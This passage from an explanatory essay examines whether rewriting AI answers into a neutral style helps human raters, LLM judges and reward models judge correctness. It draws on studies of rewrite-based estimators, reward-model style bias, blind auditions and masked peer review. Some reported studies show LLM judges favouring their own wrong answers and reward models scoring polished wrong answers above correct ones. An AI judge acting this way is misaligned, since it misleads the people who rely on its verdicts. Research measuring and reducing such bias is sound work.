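Counting also treats every change as equally serious. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) uses a five-level scale to rate claims that omit conditions or contrary evidence by how much repair they need. A level 1 claim needs none. At level 2, adding the missing detail would not much affect the main point. At level 3, the claim is too broad or too certain and needs revising. At levels 4 and 5, it must be recast or replaced. Losing Answer B's remark about the weather is probably level 2. Losing the altitude from Answer A's title is at least level 3, since it broadens the claim. The scale was made for research summaries and covers omissions, so a changed figure would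 need a separate rule.

The lists of claims can be faulty too. *DecMetrics* (2025) scores a list for completeness and for correctness, which is the share of its claims that the original entails. Models seem to be better at correctness than at completeness. In *ReqGenX* (2026), models split software requirements documents into short statements, and in most cases fewer than 3% of the statements lacked support in the source. But the lists covered only 89% to 94% of one set of documents and 76% to 87% of another.

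A claim missing from the original's list can disappear from the rewrite without anyone noticing. If the list for Answer B left out the weather, the check would not detect that the rewrite had dropped it. A person can find such omissions in a sample of answers by crossing out each phrase that the list covers and looking at what remains. Even a complete list doesn't capture order or emphasis, so these need a separate check.

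### Separating the effect of style from the rewriter's other changes

Researchers may also want to know whether the rewriter's changes affected the verdict. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) address this problem for reward models with the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE). It estimates how much a chosen attribute of an answer, such as length or sentiment, changes the model's score.

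One way to estimate how an attribute such as formality affects scores is to rewrite each formal answer informally and compare the scores of the two versions. This is better than comparing the average scores of formal and informal answers, because formal answers may also be longer or more accurate. But the rewriter may also fix typos, tidy the layout or lose a detail, and the difference in scores includes the effects of those changes.

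Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the answer a second time, back into its original style, and compare the rewrite with this round-trip rewrite. Both have passed through the rewriter, so both should have its habits. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

- formal original: 2.0
- informal rewrite: 1.6
- round-trip rewrite, formal again: 1.9

Comparing the formal original with its informal rewrite suggests that formality is worth 0.4. Comparing the round trip, in which the rewrite is made formal again, with the rewrite gives 0.3. The 0.1 difference comes from the rewriter, not from formality, because the original and the round trip are both formal and only the round trip has been through the rewriter.

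One answer proves little, because the rewriter may make different mistakes on each pass. The method averages over many answers. If R is the reward model's score, the effect for a single answer is

R(round trip) − R(rewrite), if the original is formal

R(rewrite) − R(round trip), if the original is informal

and the overall estimate is the average of these effects. Researchers can also average the two groups separately, since making formal answers informal may matter more than the reverse.

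For the errors to cancel, the rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. It can fix typos every time or half the time, as long as it is just as likely to fix them when making a text formal as when making it informal. If it lengthens answers only when making them formal, the estimate will count some of the effect of length as an effect of formality. The proof also assumes that the effects on the score add up, so that a typo lowers the score by as much in a formal answer as in an informal one. Reber and colleagues present these as conditions that guarantee the method works, and don't claim that they always hold.

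The researchers tested RATE on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, then had GPT-4o change the openings. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and the reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see" but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. The round trip, in which GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, began "It was great to see" and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with its rewrite makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by two points, while comparing the rewrite with the round trip correctly gives zero. Across the reviews, the error in the single-rewrite estimate grew as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

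A second rewrite helped less in another test, which measured whether a review's length affected how a program classified it as positive or negative. Both rewriting methods correctly showed almost no effect, but the single-rewrite estimate shifted when the researchers made long reviews more likely to be positive.

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. Comparing group averages gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. The researchers conclude that the reported bias of reward models towards length may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. This doesn't undermine the experiment with lawyers described earlier, because that experiment tested people and changed the lengths directly.

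Length is also hard to isolate with this method, because a rewriter can hardly lengthen an answer while changing "nothing else", as the prompt required. In one published example, GPT-4o added explanations to a terse list about solid-state drives, then left some of them in when it shortened the list again. Explanations that appear in both rewrites largely cancel out, but the method counts any that GPT-4o removed in the second rewrite as part of the effect of length.

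*VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to calibrate LLM judges, splits the change in a judge's response into parts due to the intended change of style, accidental changes to content, other unintended changes, and noise. Its analysis doesn't require perfect rewrites, but the effects of the accidental and other unintended changes should be small compared with that of the style change. In the example above, the 0.1 due to the rewriter is probably not small enough, since it is a third of the 0.3 due to formality.

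### Round trips with human raters

Reber and colleagues tested only models, so applying the idea to people is an inference. Human raters would replace the reward model, and researchers would compare their verdicts on neutral rewrites with those on round-trip rewrites in the original styles.

Imagine 200 pairs in which one answer has headings and bold type and the other is plain. The researchers randomly assign raters to three groups. One group sees the original pairs, another sees the neutral rewrites, and the third sees round trips, with the headings and bold type back in place. Suppose the raters choose the answer that originally had the formatting this often:

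| Version | Chose the formatted answer |
|---|---|
| Originals | 68% |
| Neutral rewrites | 55% |
| Round-trip rewrites | 63% |

Comparing the originals with the neutral rewrites would give a 13-point effect for the change of style. Using the round trips instead of the originals reduces this to 8. The other 5 points come from other changes the rewriter made, such as correcting a mistake in the plain answers. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, so most of the extra cost would be for the third group of raters.

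Restoring the original style is the hard part. If the rewriter sees the original answer, it may copy from it and bring back content that was lost in the first rewrite. It should instead get a description of the style, such as "one casual line in lower case, with a spelling mistake". Typos were an unwanted complication in the film reviews, but here they are among the cues that neutral rewriting is meant to remove. If the round trip of Answer B doesn't contain a typo, the researchers will wrongly attribute the typo's effect to the rewriter.

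The two rewrites may also introduce different errors. The rewrite into the neutral style may cut details to meet a length limit, and the rewrite back may pad the answer to recover its old length. The cut details are missing from both versions, so they don't affect the comparison. The padding appears only in the round trip, so it would be counted as a difference in style.

An estimate of the effect of style can be good even when the rewrite has seriously changed the content. If the first rewrite corrects Answer A's 96 to 90, the round trip will probably contain 90 too. Comparing the two may then measure the effect of headings and bold type quite accurately, but for an answer that neither model gave. The researchers would still need to compare the claims with those in the original to detect the change.

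## Do raters judge correctness more accurately afterwards?

No published trial seems to have asked people to judge the same answers with and without neutral rewriting, then checked their choices against known correct answers. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from LLM judges and reward models. The largest study with human experts rewrote every text, so it has no group that read the originals.

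### A model of the rater's choice

A simple model shows when rewriting should make raters more accurate and when it should make them less accurate. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, and that a rater forms an overall impression of how much better it is than the other:

impression = a + b × s + noise

Here a is the rater's sensitivity to content, s is the correct answer's advantage in style, and b is how strongly style affects the rater. If the wrong answer is better presented, s is negative. The noise covers everything else, such as a lapse of attention, and has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rater picks the correct answer if the impression is above zero.

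The style advantage varies from pair to pair. If it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ, and so does the noise, the impression has a mean of a + bμ and a variance of 1 + b²σ². The share of correct choices is then

accuracy before rewriting = Φ((a + bμ) / √(1 + b²σ²))

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A rewrite that removes all differences in style removes both terms containing b, but it may also damage the content. If r is the share of the content difference that survives, and τ is the spread of the noise that the rewriter adds, then

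accuracy after rewriting = Φ(ra / √(1 + τ²))

The figures below are illustrations and not estimates for real raters. They set a, b and σ to 1.

| Average style advantage of the correct answer (μ) | Before | After a perfect rewrite | After a flawed rewrite (r = 0.8, τ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 84% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 84% | 78% |
| −0.5 | 64% | 84% | 78% |

In the first row, style favours the wrong answer as often as the right one, so it only adds noise. Removing it raises accuracy by 8 points, but most of that gain is lost if the rewriter removes a fifth of the content difference. With the same added noise, losing about 26% of the content difference would cancel the gain. If the rewriter silently corrects the wrong answer, r is zero for that pair and the rater has to guess.

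In the second row, the correct answer has the better style in about 69% of pairs, so style is a useful clue and even a perfect rewrite lowers accuracy. A perfect rewrite breaks even at a μ of about 0.41, where the correct answer has the better style in about two-thirds of pairs.

Real comparisons can easily be like this, since a model that knows more may also write better. In the experiment with lawyers described earlier, the better output was almost always the longer one, and the researchers' calculation implied that the lawyers would have been less successful if the outputs had been equally long. The same principle applies here, although success in that experiment meant agreeing with an intended order of quality, which isn't quite the same as spotting a correct answer.

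Rewriting also does little for raters who can barely judge the content. If a is 0.3 instead of 1 and μ is 0, a perfect rewrite raises accuracy only from 58% to 62%. If a is zero, the rater is guessing both before and after the rewrite.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that *a* stays fixed. Raters who can't judge by layout may read more closely, which would increase *a*. But a long answer without headings may be harder to follow, which would reduce *a*.

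### LLM judges that wrote one of the answers

Mahbub and Feng had LLM judges compare their own answers with a rival's, and measured the judges' accuracy before and after a change of wording. The five judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. The questions came from QuALITY, a set about stories and magazine articles that average around 4,200 words. Each answer consisted of one of four options and a reason for choosing it.

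People had already labelled the correct options, so the researchers could check whether each verdict was right. They kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer. They also showed each pair in both orders and discarded verdicts that changed with the order.

The more capable models were better judges overall, but their accuracy fell sharply when their own answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, but according to the answer key it should have won 66%. When their own answer was wrong, judges that recognised it as theirs were also more likely to choose it, with a correlation of 0.63.

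Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made all five judges more accurate when that answer was wrong. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more judges:

| LLM judge | Accuracy when its own answer was wrong, original | After synonym replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

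These gains are modest, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

The effect is more mixed across all pairs, including those where the judge's own answer was right. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three, with a 5.35% gain for Llama-3.1-8B and a 2.8% drop for DeepSeek-V3. The drop makes sense if DeepSeek-V3's preference for its own style works like a positive μ. Its own answer was right in 66% of its comparisons, so the preference often led it to the correct choice. Weakening the preference helps when its answer is wrong, but can hurt in the more common case where its answer is right. Small models didn't all gain as much as Llama-3.1-8B, since Qwen2.5-7B gained only 0.49%.

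Paraphrasing the rival's answer into the judge's style had the opposite effect, making judges recognise their own answers more often and judge less accurately when those answers were wrong. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the judge's preference for the conclusion it already agrees with, which they call shared belief.

They tested this by swapping the explanations. The judge saw its original choice with an explanation written by the rival, and the rival's choice with an explanation written by the judge. The three stronger models became more inclined to choose the rival's correct option when they had written its explanation. The weaker models tended to stick with their original wrong option.

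So for the stronger models, a familiar explanation could outweigh belief. But an explanation contains arguments as well as style, and a model may rate its own arguments as more convincing. The swap therefore can't show how much of the effect came from style.

The model of the rater's choice can produce a result like the one with paraphrasing. Suppose the correct answer's better content is worth 1 and the judge's mistaken belief is worth −1.5, for a total of −0.5. If style favours either answer equally often, and b and σ are still 1, the judge is right 36% of the time. Removing style lowers this to 31%, because style had sometimes pushed the judge towards the right answer by chance. Removing style can therefore make a rater who already believes something false wrong more often.

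The same may happen with people who already have a belief about the answer. A rater who is wrongly sure that water boils at 96 °C at 3,000 metres will choose Answer A in any style, and may do so more consistently after a neutral rewrite. But the LLM judges had answered every question themselves, so they always had a prior opinion, and the test focused on cases where that opinion was wrong. A human rater often has no opinion about the boiling point to be misled by, and might look it up.

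People also don't usually judge their own writing, so the part of the effect that depends on self-recognition shouldn't apply to them. It could apply when raters compare a model's answer with one they or a colleague wrote. The study didn't test either case, because its human annotators never chose between a right answer and a wrong one.

Neither experiment put both answers into a third, neutral style, and Mahbub and Feng note that they didn't explore changing both. Their experiment with restyled code also measured accuracy. Two LLM judges compared programs by Llama models with programs by six rivals, in cases where the Llama program was wrong. Restyling raised accuracy in eight of the twelve combinations of judge and rival and left it unchanged in the other four. Some combinations seem to include very few programs, so a rise from 14% to 36% could mean only three more correct verdicts.

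### Reward models with matched and mismatched styles

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test on reward models in *RM-Bench*. They collected more than 1,300 pairs of right and wrong answers about general knowledge, maths, code and safety. For general knowledge, they had GPT-4o put factual errors into correct answers. For maths and code, they sampled several solutions to each problem and used answer keys or software tests to pick a right one and a wrong one.

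Each answer came in three styles. The first was GPT-4o's usual output, which was detailed and had markdown. The researchers then had GPT-4o remove the markdown without changing the content, and finally summarise the plain version. Pairing each style of the correct answer with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The two answers share a style in three of these, the correct answer has the more elaborate style in another three, and the wrong answer does in the rest. The table shows how often five of the twenty best reward models scored the correct answer higher.

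| Reward model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

These are 2024 models, but the benchmark is still in use. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on reducing bias in reward models, treats high accuracy in all three conditions as the sign that a model scores content. None of the five models comes close to that. Skywork's model had the highest average, yet it did slightly worse than chance when the wrong answer was more elaborate. SOLAR is an exception, and apparently gives plainer answers higher scores.

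Whether matching the styles improves accuracy depends on how often style favoured the correct answer before. If it favoured right and wrong answers equally often, Skywork's accuracy on mismatched pairs is the average of 89.0% and 46.6%, or 67.8%, and matching the styles raises it by about 7 points. The same calculation gives gains of 3 to 7 points for all twenty models. But if the more elaborate answer is correct in about 66% of pairs, Skywork's gain disappears, and above that percentage, matching the styles makes it less accurate. The illustration with human raters has a similar break-even point, but only by coincidence.

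The low scores in the last column probably overstate the effect of style. For general-knowledge questions, the summarised correct answers averaged 40 tokens (words or parts of words), while the wrong answers with markdown averaged 489. Besides the error, the longer answers probably contained a lot of true information that the summaries left out. A reward model that credits this information is responding partly to content.

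Matching the styles also doesn't make a reward model better at detecting errors. Liu and colleagues give an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. One reward model gave 4.48 to an answer that correctly said this illustrates quantum superposition and 4.47 to an otherwise identical answer that said "entanglement", so it barely distinguished the right answer from the wrong one even when their styles matched. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

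*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark to test a different way of scoring. A language model writes a list of criteria for each question, another model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is the share it meets. Style can still affect the score if some criteria concern presentation. For a question asking for the capital of Australia, if one criterion requires the right answer and two concern presentation, a plain "Canberra" scores one out of three, while a well-presented wrong answer scores two.

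The researchers kept the correct answer concise and varied the style of the wrong one. Accuracy generally fell when the wrong answer was longer or used markdown, most sharply for general knowledge and safety. This shows that these cues can still affect recent models. But the correct answer never had the better style, so the test could not show how much style can help accuracy.

Their own method reduced the decline by dropping criteria that don't improve a good answer. It was more accurate than criteria written in a single pass whenever the wrong answer was more elaborate. The method didn't change the answers, so this is evidence for judging by better criteria, not for rewriting.

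### Less bias is not the same as more accuracy

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured style bias and accuracy separately. The researchers took ideas from 600 machine-learning conference papers and used DeepSeek-V3 to write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by making the idea sound grander or more confident. Others changed the substance by removing support for the idea, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information. Two people checked 320 versions against the original ideas and found that 93.1% kept the original scientific substance.

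LLM judges scored every version, and the researchers calculated three measures:

- The style bias index is the average change in score when only the style changes, so lower is better.
- The substance recognition rate is the share of pairs in which the version with better substance gets the higher score.
- The adversarial win rate is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain prose scores higher than a weak idea in persuasive prose.

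The researchers then trained a small model to write a note about each idea's style. The note includes the name of the style, an estimate of how far it departs from a neutral presentation, and instructions for the LLM judge on how to avoid rewarding it. The judge receives the note with the original text, which separates style from content without any rewriting. The results below are averages for four general-purpose judges.

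| Measure | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Style bias index | 0.566 | 0.501 |
| Substance recognition rate | 0.504 | 0.759 |
| Adversarial win rate | 0.554 | 0.899 |

The bias index fell by only 11%, while the two measures of accuracy improved greatly. The index rose for two of the four judges. Averaged over the three test settings, Qwen3.5-27B's index rose from 0.28 to 0.51, even though its substance recognition rate rose from 0.46 to 0.88. Reduced sensitivity to style therefore can't explain all of the improvement.

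The versions include hollow and flawed ideas, so part of the explanation may be that a judge could also infer weak content from a note that correctly identifies the version. A neutral rewrite would provide no such hint.

The index itself is also a blunt measure. It compares the change in score from the plain version to the styled one with the change from the plain version to a simple paraphrase:

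|(styled − plain) − (paraphrase − plain)| = |styled − paraphrase|

The plain version's score cancels out, so the index is the average gap between the scores of the styled version and the paraphrase. A judge whose scores varied at random would have a positive index even if it preferred no style.

A very low index can be just as misleading. When OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, received background literature from the idea's field, its bias index was 0.078, but its substance recognition rate and adversarial win rate were zero. Ji and colleagues suggest it was giving nearly the same score to everything. Neutral rewrites could produce a similarly misleading low index if they made every answer vague.

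### What happened when experts carried out the research ideas

The earlier study comparing research ideas from people and AI put every proposal through the same rewriter before experts reviewed it. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well those reviews predicted results. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher spent about 100 hours, then submitted the code and a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

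The table gives average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after the researchers carried them out.

| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On the rewritten proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After the projects, the AI ideas' scores fell much further, and they ended up behind on all four. These final differences weren't statistically significant when the researchers counted each idea once, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better. For most measures, an idea's score before the project was only weakly related to its score afterwards.

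Matching the proposals' style was therefore not enough for experts to predict which ideas would work. It could still have helped, but nobody reviewed the original proposals, so we don't know whether reviewers would have overrated the AI ideas by more or by less without the rewriting.

The reviewers' comments suggest that most of the difficulty had little to do with style. At first, many assumed the method would work, and one wrote that success was "pretty hard to predict". Once they had the results, almost all of them considered performance, and they paid more attention to missing comparisons, weak measurements and high computing costs.

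Some attractive plans also proved impractical. One AI proposal, about adapting a model's answers to different cultures, planned to have native speakers and cultural experts rate them, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six of the AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but none of the human ideas did. Excluding those six didn't change the main result.

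A faithful rewriter had to keep the plan to recruit native speakers because it was part of the proposal's content. They would also have to keep a method that sounds promising but doesn't work. A reviewer who sees only the neutrally written proposal still has to guess whether either would work.

The final scores are still opinions, unlike the answer key in QuALITY. The reviewers read papers by different researchers, and nobody rewrote those papers into a common style. Random assignment should have spread good and bad writers across both groups, although with 43 projects some imbalance is likely. The reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for code quality and for how closely each project followed the original idea, so poor execution probably doesn't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further.

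## What do blind auditions, anonymous applications and masked peer review show?

When an orchestra puts a screen between a violinist and the jury, the jury still hears the same performance. A neutral rewrite changes the answer itself and can alter its facts, for example by turning 96 °C into 90 °C. Blind auditions and similar practices are therefore useful evidence about what happens when evaluators lose information, but they don't show whether a rewriter keeps an answer's content.

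These practices also differ in how much they alter the work.

| Practice | What the evaluator no longer sees | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Blind audition | The player | The music stays the same |
| Masked peer review | The authors' names | The paper loses only details that identify the authors |
| Anonymous application | The applicant's name and other personal details | The application loses some of its information |
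| Retyped essay | The handwriting | The words stay the same but look different |
| Neutral rewrite | The original register, length and layout | Most of the words may change |

### Blind auditions

Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, studied how screens affected women's chances at major American orchestras, most of which introduced screens in the 1970s and 1980s. Candidates played behind heavy cloth or a large room divider, and the jury knew them only by number. Some orchestras also laid a carpet because footsteps could reveal a player's sex. Without a carpet, the personnel manager might ask a woman to take off her shoes and then make the sound of footsteps for her.

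The researchers had audition records from eight orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians and 588 rounds between the late 1950s and 1995. They also had lists of the players at eleven orchestras.

In a simple comparison, women's success rate was 2.2 percentage points below men's in auditions that were blind throughout and 0.6 points above men's in the others. Goldin and Rouse suggest that screens encouraged weaker female players to apply, although they couldn't show this from their data. They therefore focused on musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen, which holds each person's ability roughly constant.

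This reversed the result for some rounds. In preliminary rounds not followed by a semifinal, these women advanced 28.6% of the time with a screen and 19.3% without one, while the men advanced 20.2% of the time with a screen and 22.5% without. The table shows how much the screen changed women's chances relative to men's, after adjusting for the year, the instrument and several features of the audition.

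| Round | Estimated change (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | +11.1 | 6.7 |
| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | −2.5 | 25.1 |
| Semifinal | −23.5 | 13.3 |
| Final | +33.1 | 18.1 |

By the usual standard, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. None of these four estimates meets that standard. Goldin and Rouse describe the first and last as significant, but they are significant only by a looser standard that accepts a one-in-ten risk of a false alarm. They also tested whether women did better with a screen than without one, regardless of how the men did. The result for finals meets the usual standard (p = 0.042), and the result for preliminary rounds just misses it (p = 0.063).

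The large estimate for finals depends on very few performances. Among musicians who had played finals both ways, women won 4 of 17 with a screen and 2 of 23 without. If the screen made no difference and the performances were independent, at least four of the six wins would fall in screened finals by chance about one time in five.

The estimated effects on who was hired are also uncertain. In the audition records, completely blind auditions raised a woman's chance of being hired, relative to a man's, by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3. Based on the lists of players, screens made a new member an estimated 7.5 percentage points more likely to be a woman. Neither estimate is statistically significant.

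Even so, the article concludes that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50% and her chance of winning a final severalfold. The statistician Andrew Gelman couldn't work out where the 50% came from, according to The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed?* (2019). Goldin replied that it came from looking only at cases involving the same people. That fits the percentages above, since going from 19.3% to 28.6% is a rise of 48%.

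Pallesen argued in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* (2019) that the study contains no statistically significant evidence that screens helped women. Graph Paper Diaries' *From the Archives* (2019) quotes Gelman's view that these objections were not new, because Goldin and Rouse had been "pretty clear" about the study's limitations. Their abstract mentions large standard errors and one persistent effect in the opposite direction. They had also become more cautious before publication. Their 1997 working paper credited screens with between 30% and 55% of the increase in women among new hires, but the published article gives only the 30% figure.

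People who cite this study as proof that hiding a cue makes judgments fairer are relying on a few finals and estimates with wide margins of error. These estimates don't show that screens had no effect, either.

### Later evidence from orchestras

Other researchers can't check the audition results directly, because the orchestras supplied their records in confidence. In *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, Fang and O'Flaherty (2020) instead rebuilt most of the lists of players and used them to study Asian musicians, whom they identified by surname. They also worked out which orchestras eight of the eleven were, and found that seven orchestras had switched from open to screened auditions during the study period. After adjusting for year and orchestra, they found that orchestras hired about four times as many Asian musicians when they used screens as when they didn't.

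This estimate is large compared with its standard error, but it has other weaknesses. The number of Asian musicians with classical training was growing over the same decades. Adjusting for the year accounts for this growth only if it reached every orchestra at the same pace. Fang and O'Flaherty also had no records of who applied, so they can't tell how much of the effect came from juries changing their decisions and how much came from more Asian musicians choosing to audition.

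For *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (2024), Parodi, Périvier and colleagues collected new records from 13 French orchestras, mainly from the 2010s. They suspected that a jury's bias might depend on the instrument, since women are common among French flautists and rare among trombonists. Their main analysis covers 1,339 performances after the first round. To avoid counting an earlier jury's bias twice, they used only rounds in which every candidate had already passed a screened round.

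Their published coefficients imply the following odds of advancing for a woman compared with a man, where 1 means equal odds.

| Women among the instrument's players | With a screen | Without a screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Juries who could see the players favoured whichever sex usually plays the instrument, but the rarer sex did better when players auditioned behind a screen. Parodi and colleagues think this is because girls who take up the trombone face more discouragement than boys do, so only very good female trombonists persist long enough to audition.

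The interaction between sex, instrument and screen is significant at the 1% level, so this is stronger statistical evidence than the American study provides. The interaction could also explain how screens might strongly affect individual decisions but have little effect on women's average success, since gains on one instrument would offset losses on another. The analysis assumes that musicians don't choose auditions according to whether there is a screen. That seems reasonable, because permanent posts are so scarce that most players can't be selective.

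It also assumes that a jury behind a screen picks the better player, which none of these studies tests independently. In *Well worth conducting a study on orchestral bias* (2000), an interview in The Daily Princetonian, Rouse suggested that seeing and talking to musicians might help a committee judge them. She had considered checking whether turnover rose after auditions became blind, which could be a sign that screened juries were choosing people who didn't fit. Orchestras seem to share some of this concern, since few use a screen in the final and many have the winner play with the orchestra for a trial period before offering a permanent post.

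### Anonymous applications

When a screen hides the musician, the jury can still hear everything it needs to judge the sound, but a recruiter who reads an application without a name may lose information that would have helped to interpret the rest.

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) describes a randomised trial with the French public employment service. Firms that agreed to take part received either ordinary or anonymous résumés. Anonymity was meant to protect candidates who were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in deprived neighbourhoods, but the participating firms were less likely to interview and hire these candidates when the résumés were anonymous.

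The researchers offer two explanations that work together. Firms could refuse to take part, so those that agreed may already have been unusually well disposed towards minority candidates. Anonymity then stopped these firms from making allowances. For example, a sympathetic recruiter who knows that an applicant comes from an area with few jobs may not count a two-year gap in work against them, but can't make that allowance once the name and address are removed.

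This suggests that anonymity might have helped at the firms that refused to take part, if they were more hostile, though the trial can't confirm it. The trial showed that removing a cue can hurt the people it was meant to help when evaluators had been using the cue to favour them.

The same thing may have happened in the semifinals of the American auditions, the one round where the screen consistently seemed to hurt women. Goldin and Rouse suggest that juries who wanted more women in the final could favor them only without a screen.

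In *Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?*, Åslund and Nordström Skans (2012) studied public-sector hiring in Gothenburg, Sweden. Anonymous applications were associated with better chances of an interview for both women and applicants of non-Western origin, but only the women received more job offers. One possible reason is that interviewers could see the candidates, so any bias against non-Western applicants could return at that stage. The city did not assign the procedure at random, which makes its effect harder to separate from other differences between the workplaces.

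Independent Women's *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019) mentions an Australian trial in which removing identifying details made women less likely to be shortlisted. This is a second-hand account by an advocacy group, but the result fits the French explanation, because recruiters who had been favouring women could no longer do so.

Style can provide useful context too. Answer B, "roughly 90, it varies a bit with teh weather", is obviously a quick reply, so a rater may forgive it for not explaining why water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, just as a recruiter may forgive a gap in a résumé. The neutral rewrite keeps every claim but turns the reply into two complete sentences. It no longer looks like a quick reply, so the missing explanation looks like a failure in an answer that had room for one.

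Whether that allowance was fair depends on the purpose of the comparison. A rater checking which answer states the right temperature shouldn't need the allowance. But if the rater is deciding which reply would help someone in a hurry, brevity matters, and the rewrite has hidden it.

### Masked peer review

Scientific journals and conferences often hide authors' names from reviewers. *Reviewer Bias in Single- Versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) tested the effect of this at a computer science conference. Each submission had four reviewers, only two of whom could see the authors' names.

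Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and by people at top universities and companies. After allowing for the masked reviewers' scores, the odds of a favourable recommendation were 1.63 times as high for a famous author, 1.58 times for a top university and 2.10 times for a top company. A paper with an otherwise even chance of a favourable recommendation would have about a 62% chance with a famous author and about a 68% chance with a top company.

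This design is cleaner than that of the orchestra studies because both kinds of reviewer judged the same paper at the same time. But it compares reviewers with each other, not with an independent record of which papers were good. The difference between them might come purely from the prestige of a famous author's name, or some of it might be useful information, if the name is a fair clue that the experiments were done carefully.

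Masking works only if reviewers can't guess who wrote a paper. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues and colleagues (2018) asked reviewers at three software and programming-language conferences to guess. Between 74% and 90% of the reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who considered themselves experts on a paper's subject guessed more often, but were no more likely to be right. Wrong guesses may also do harm, since a reviewer who mistakes a student's paper for a famous professor's may be kinder to it.

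Goldin and Rouse contrast masked peer review with blind auditions. A referee gets a whole paper, with its distinctive prose, methods and citations, while a musician plays short prescribed excerpts for five or ten minutes and has little room to show an individual style. Musicians and personnel managers told Goldin and Rouse that jury members who try to guess who is playing are usually wrong.

An AI answer is much more like the research paper than the set audition excerpt, because the model chooses what to mention and where to start. Those choices survive a faithful rewrite, as the earlier classifier tests showed. A neutral rewrite would resemble the excerpt only if both models had to make the same points in the same order, and then there might be little left to compare.

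Hiding the names also doesn't change the prose. For *Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-Based Peer Review*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 anonymised conference papers in different styles. One pair of versions differed in how confident the wording was, and another in whether the English had features typical of native or non-native writers. LLM judges then reviewed each version separately.

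The judges consistently favoured the confident versions. Whether the English was native or non-native had a much smaller effect, which varied from judge to judge. An author whose name is hidden can therefore still gain from sounding confident, at least when a model reviews the work.

The experiment used rewriting to create differences in style, whereas a neutral rewriter removes them, but it had the same problem with hedges. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, against 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. The researchers told the rewriter to keep the scope of each claim and the evidence for it, and they treat the added caution as style. An automatic check of factual consistency gave the cautious versions the lowest score of the four, 0.895 out of 1, which rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedging and boosting words before checking. Embedding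 similarity was barely affected by the change, at 0.998.

But a paper with nine times as many hedges makes weaker claims, and a reviewer could reasonably mark it down for that. The result is still worrying because the experiments had not changed.

### Authorship labels

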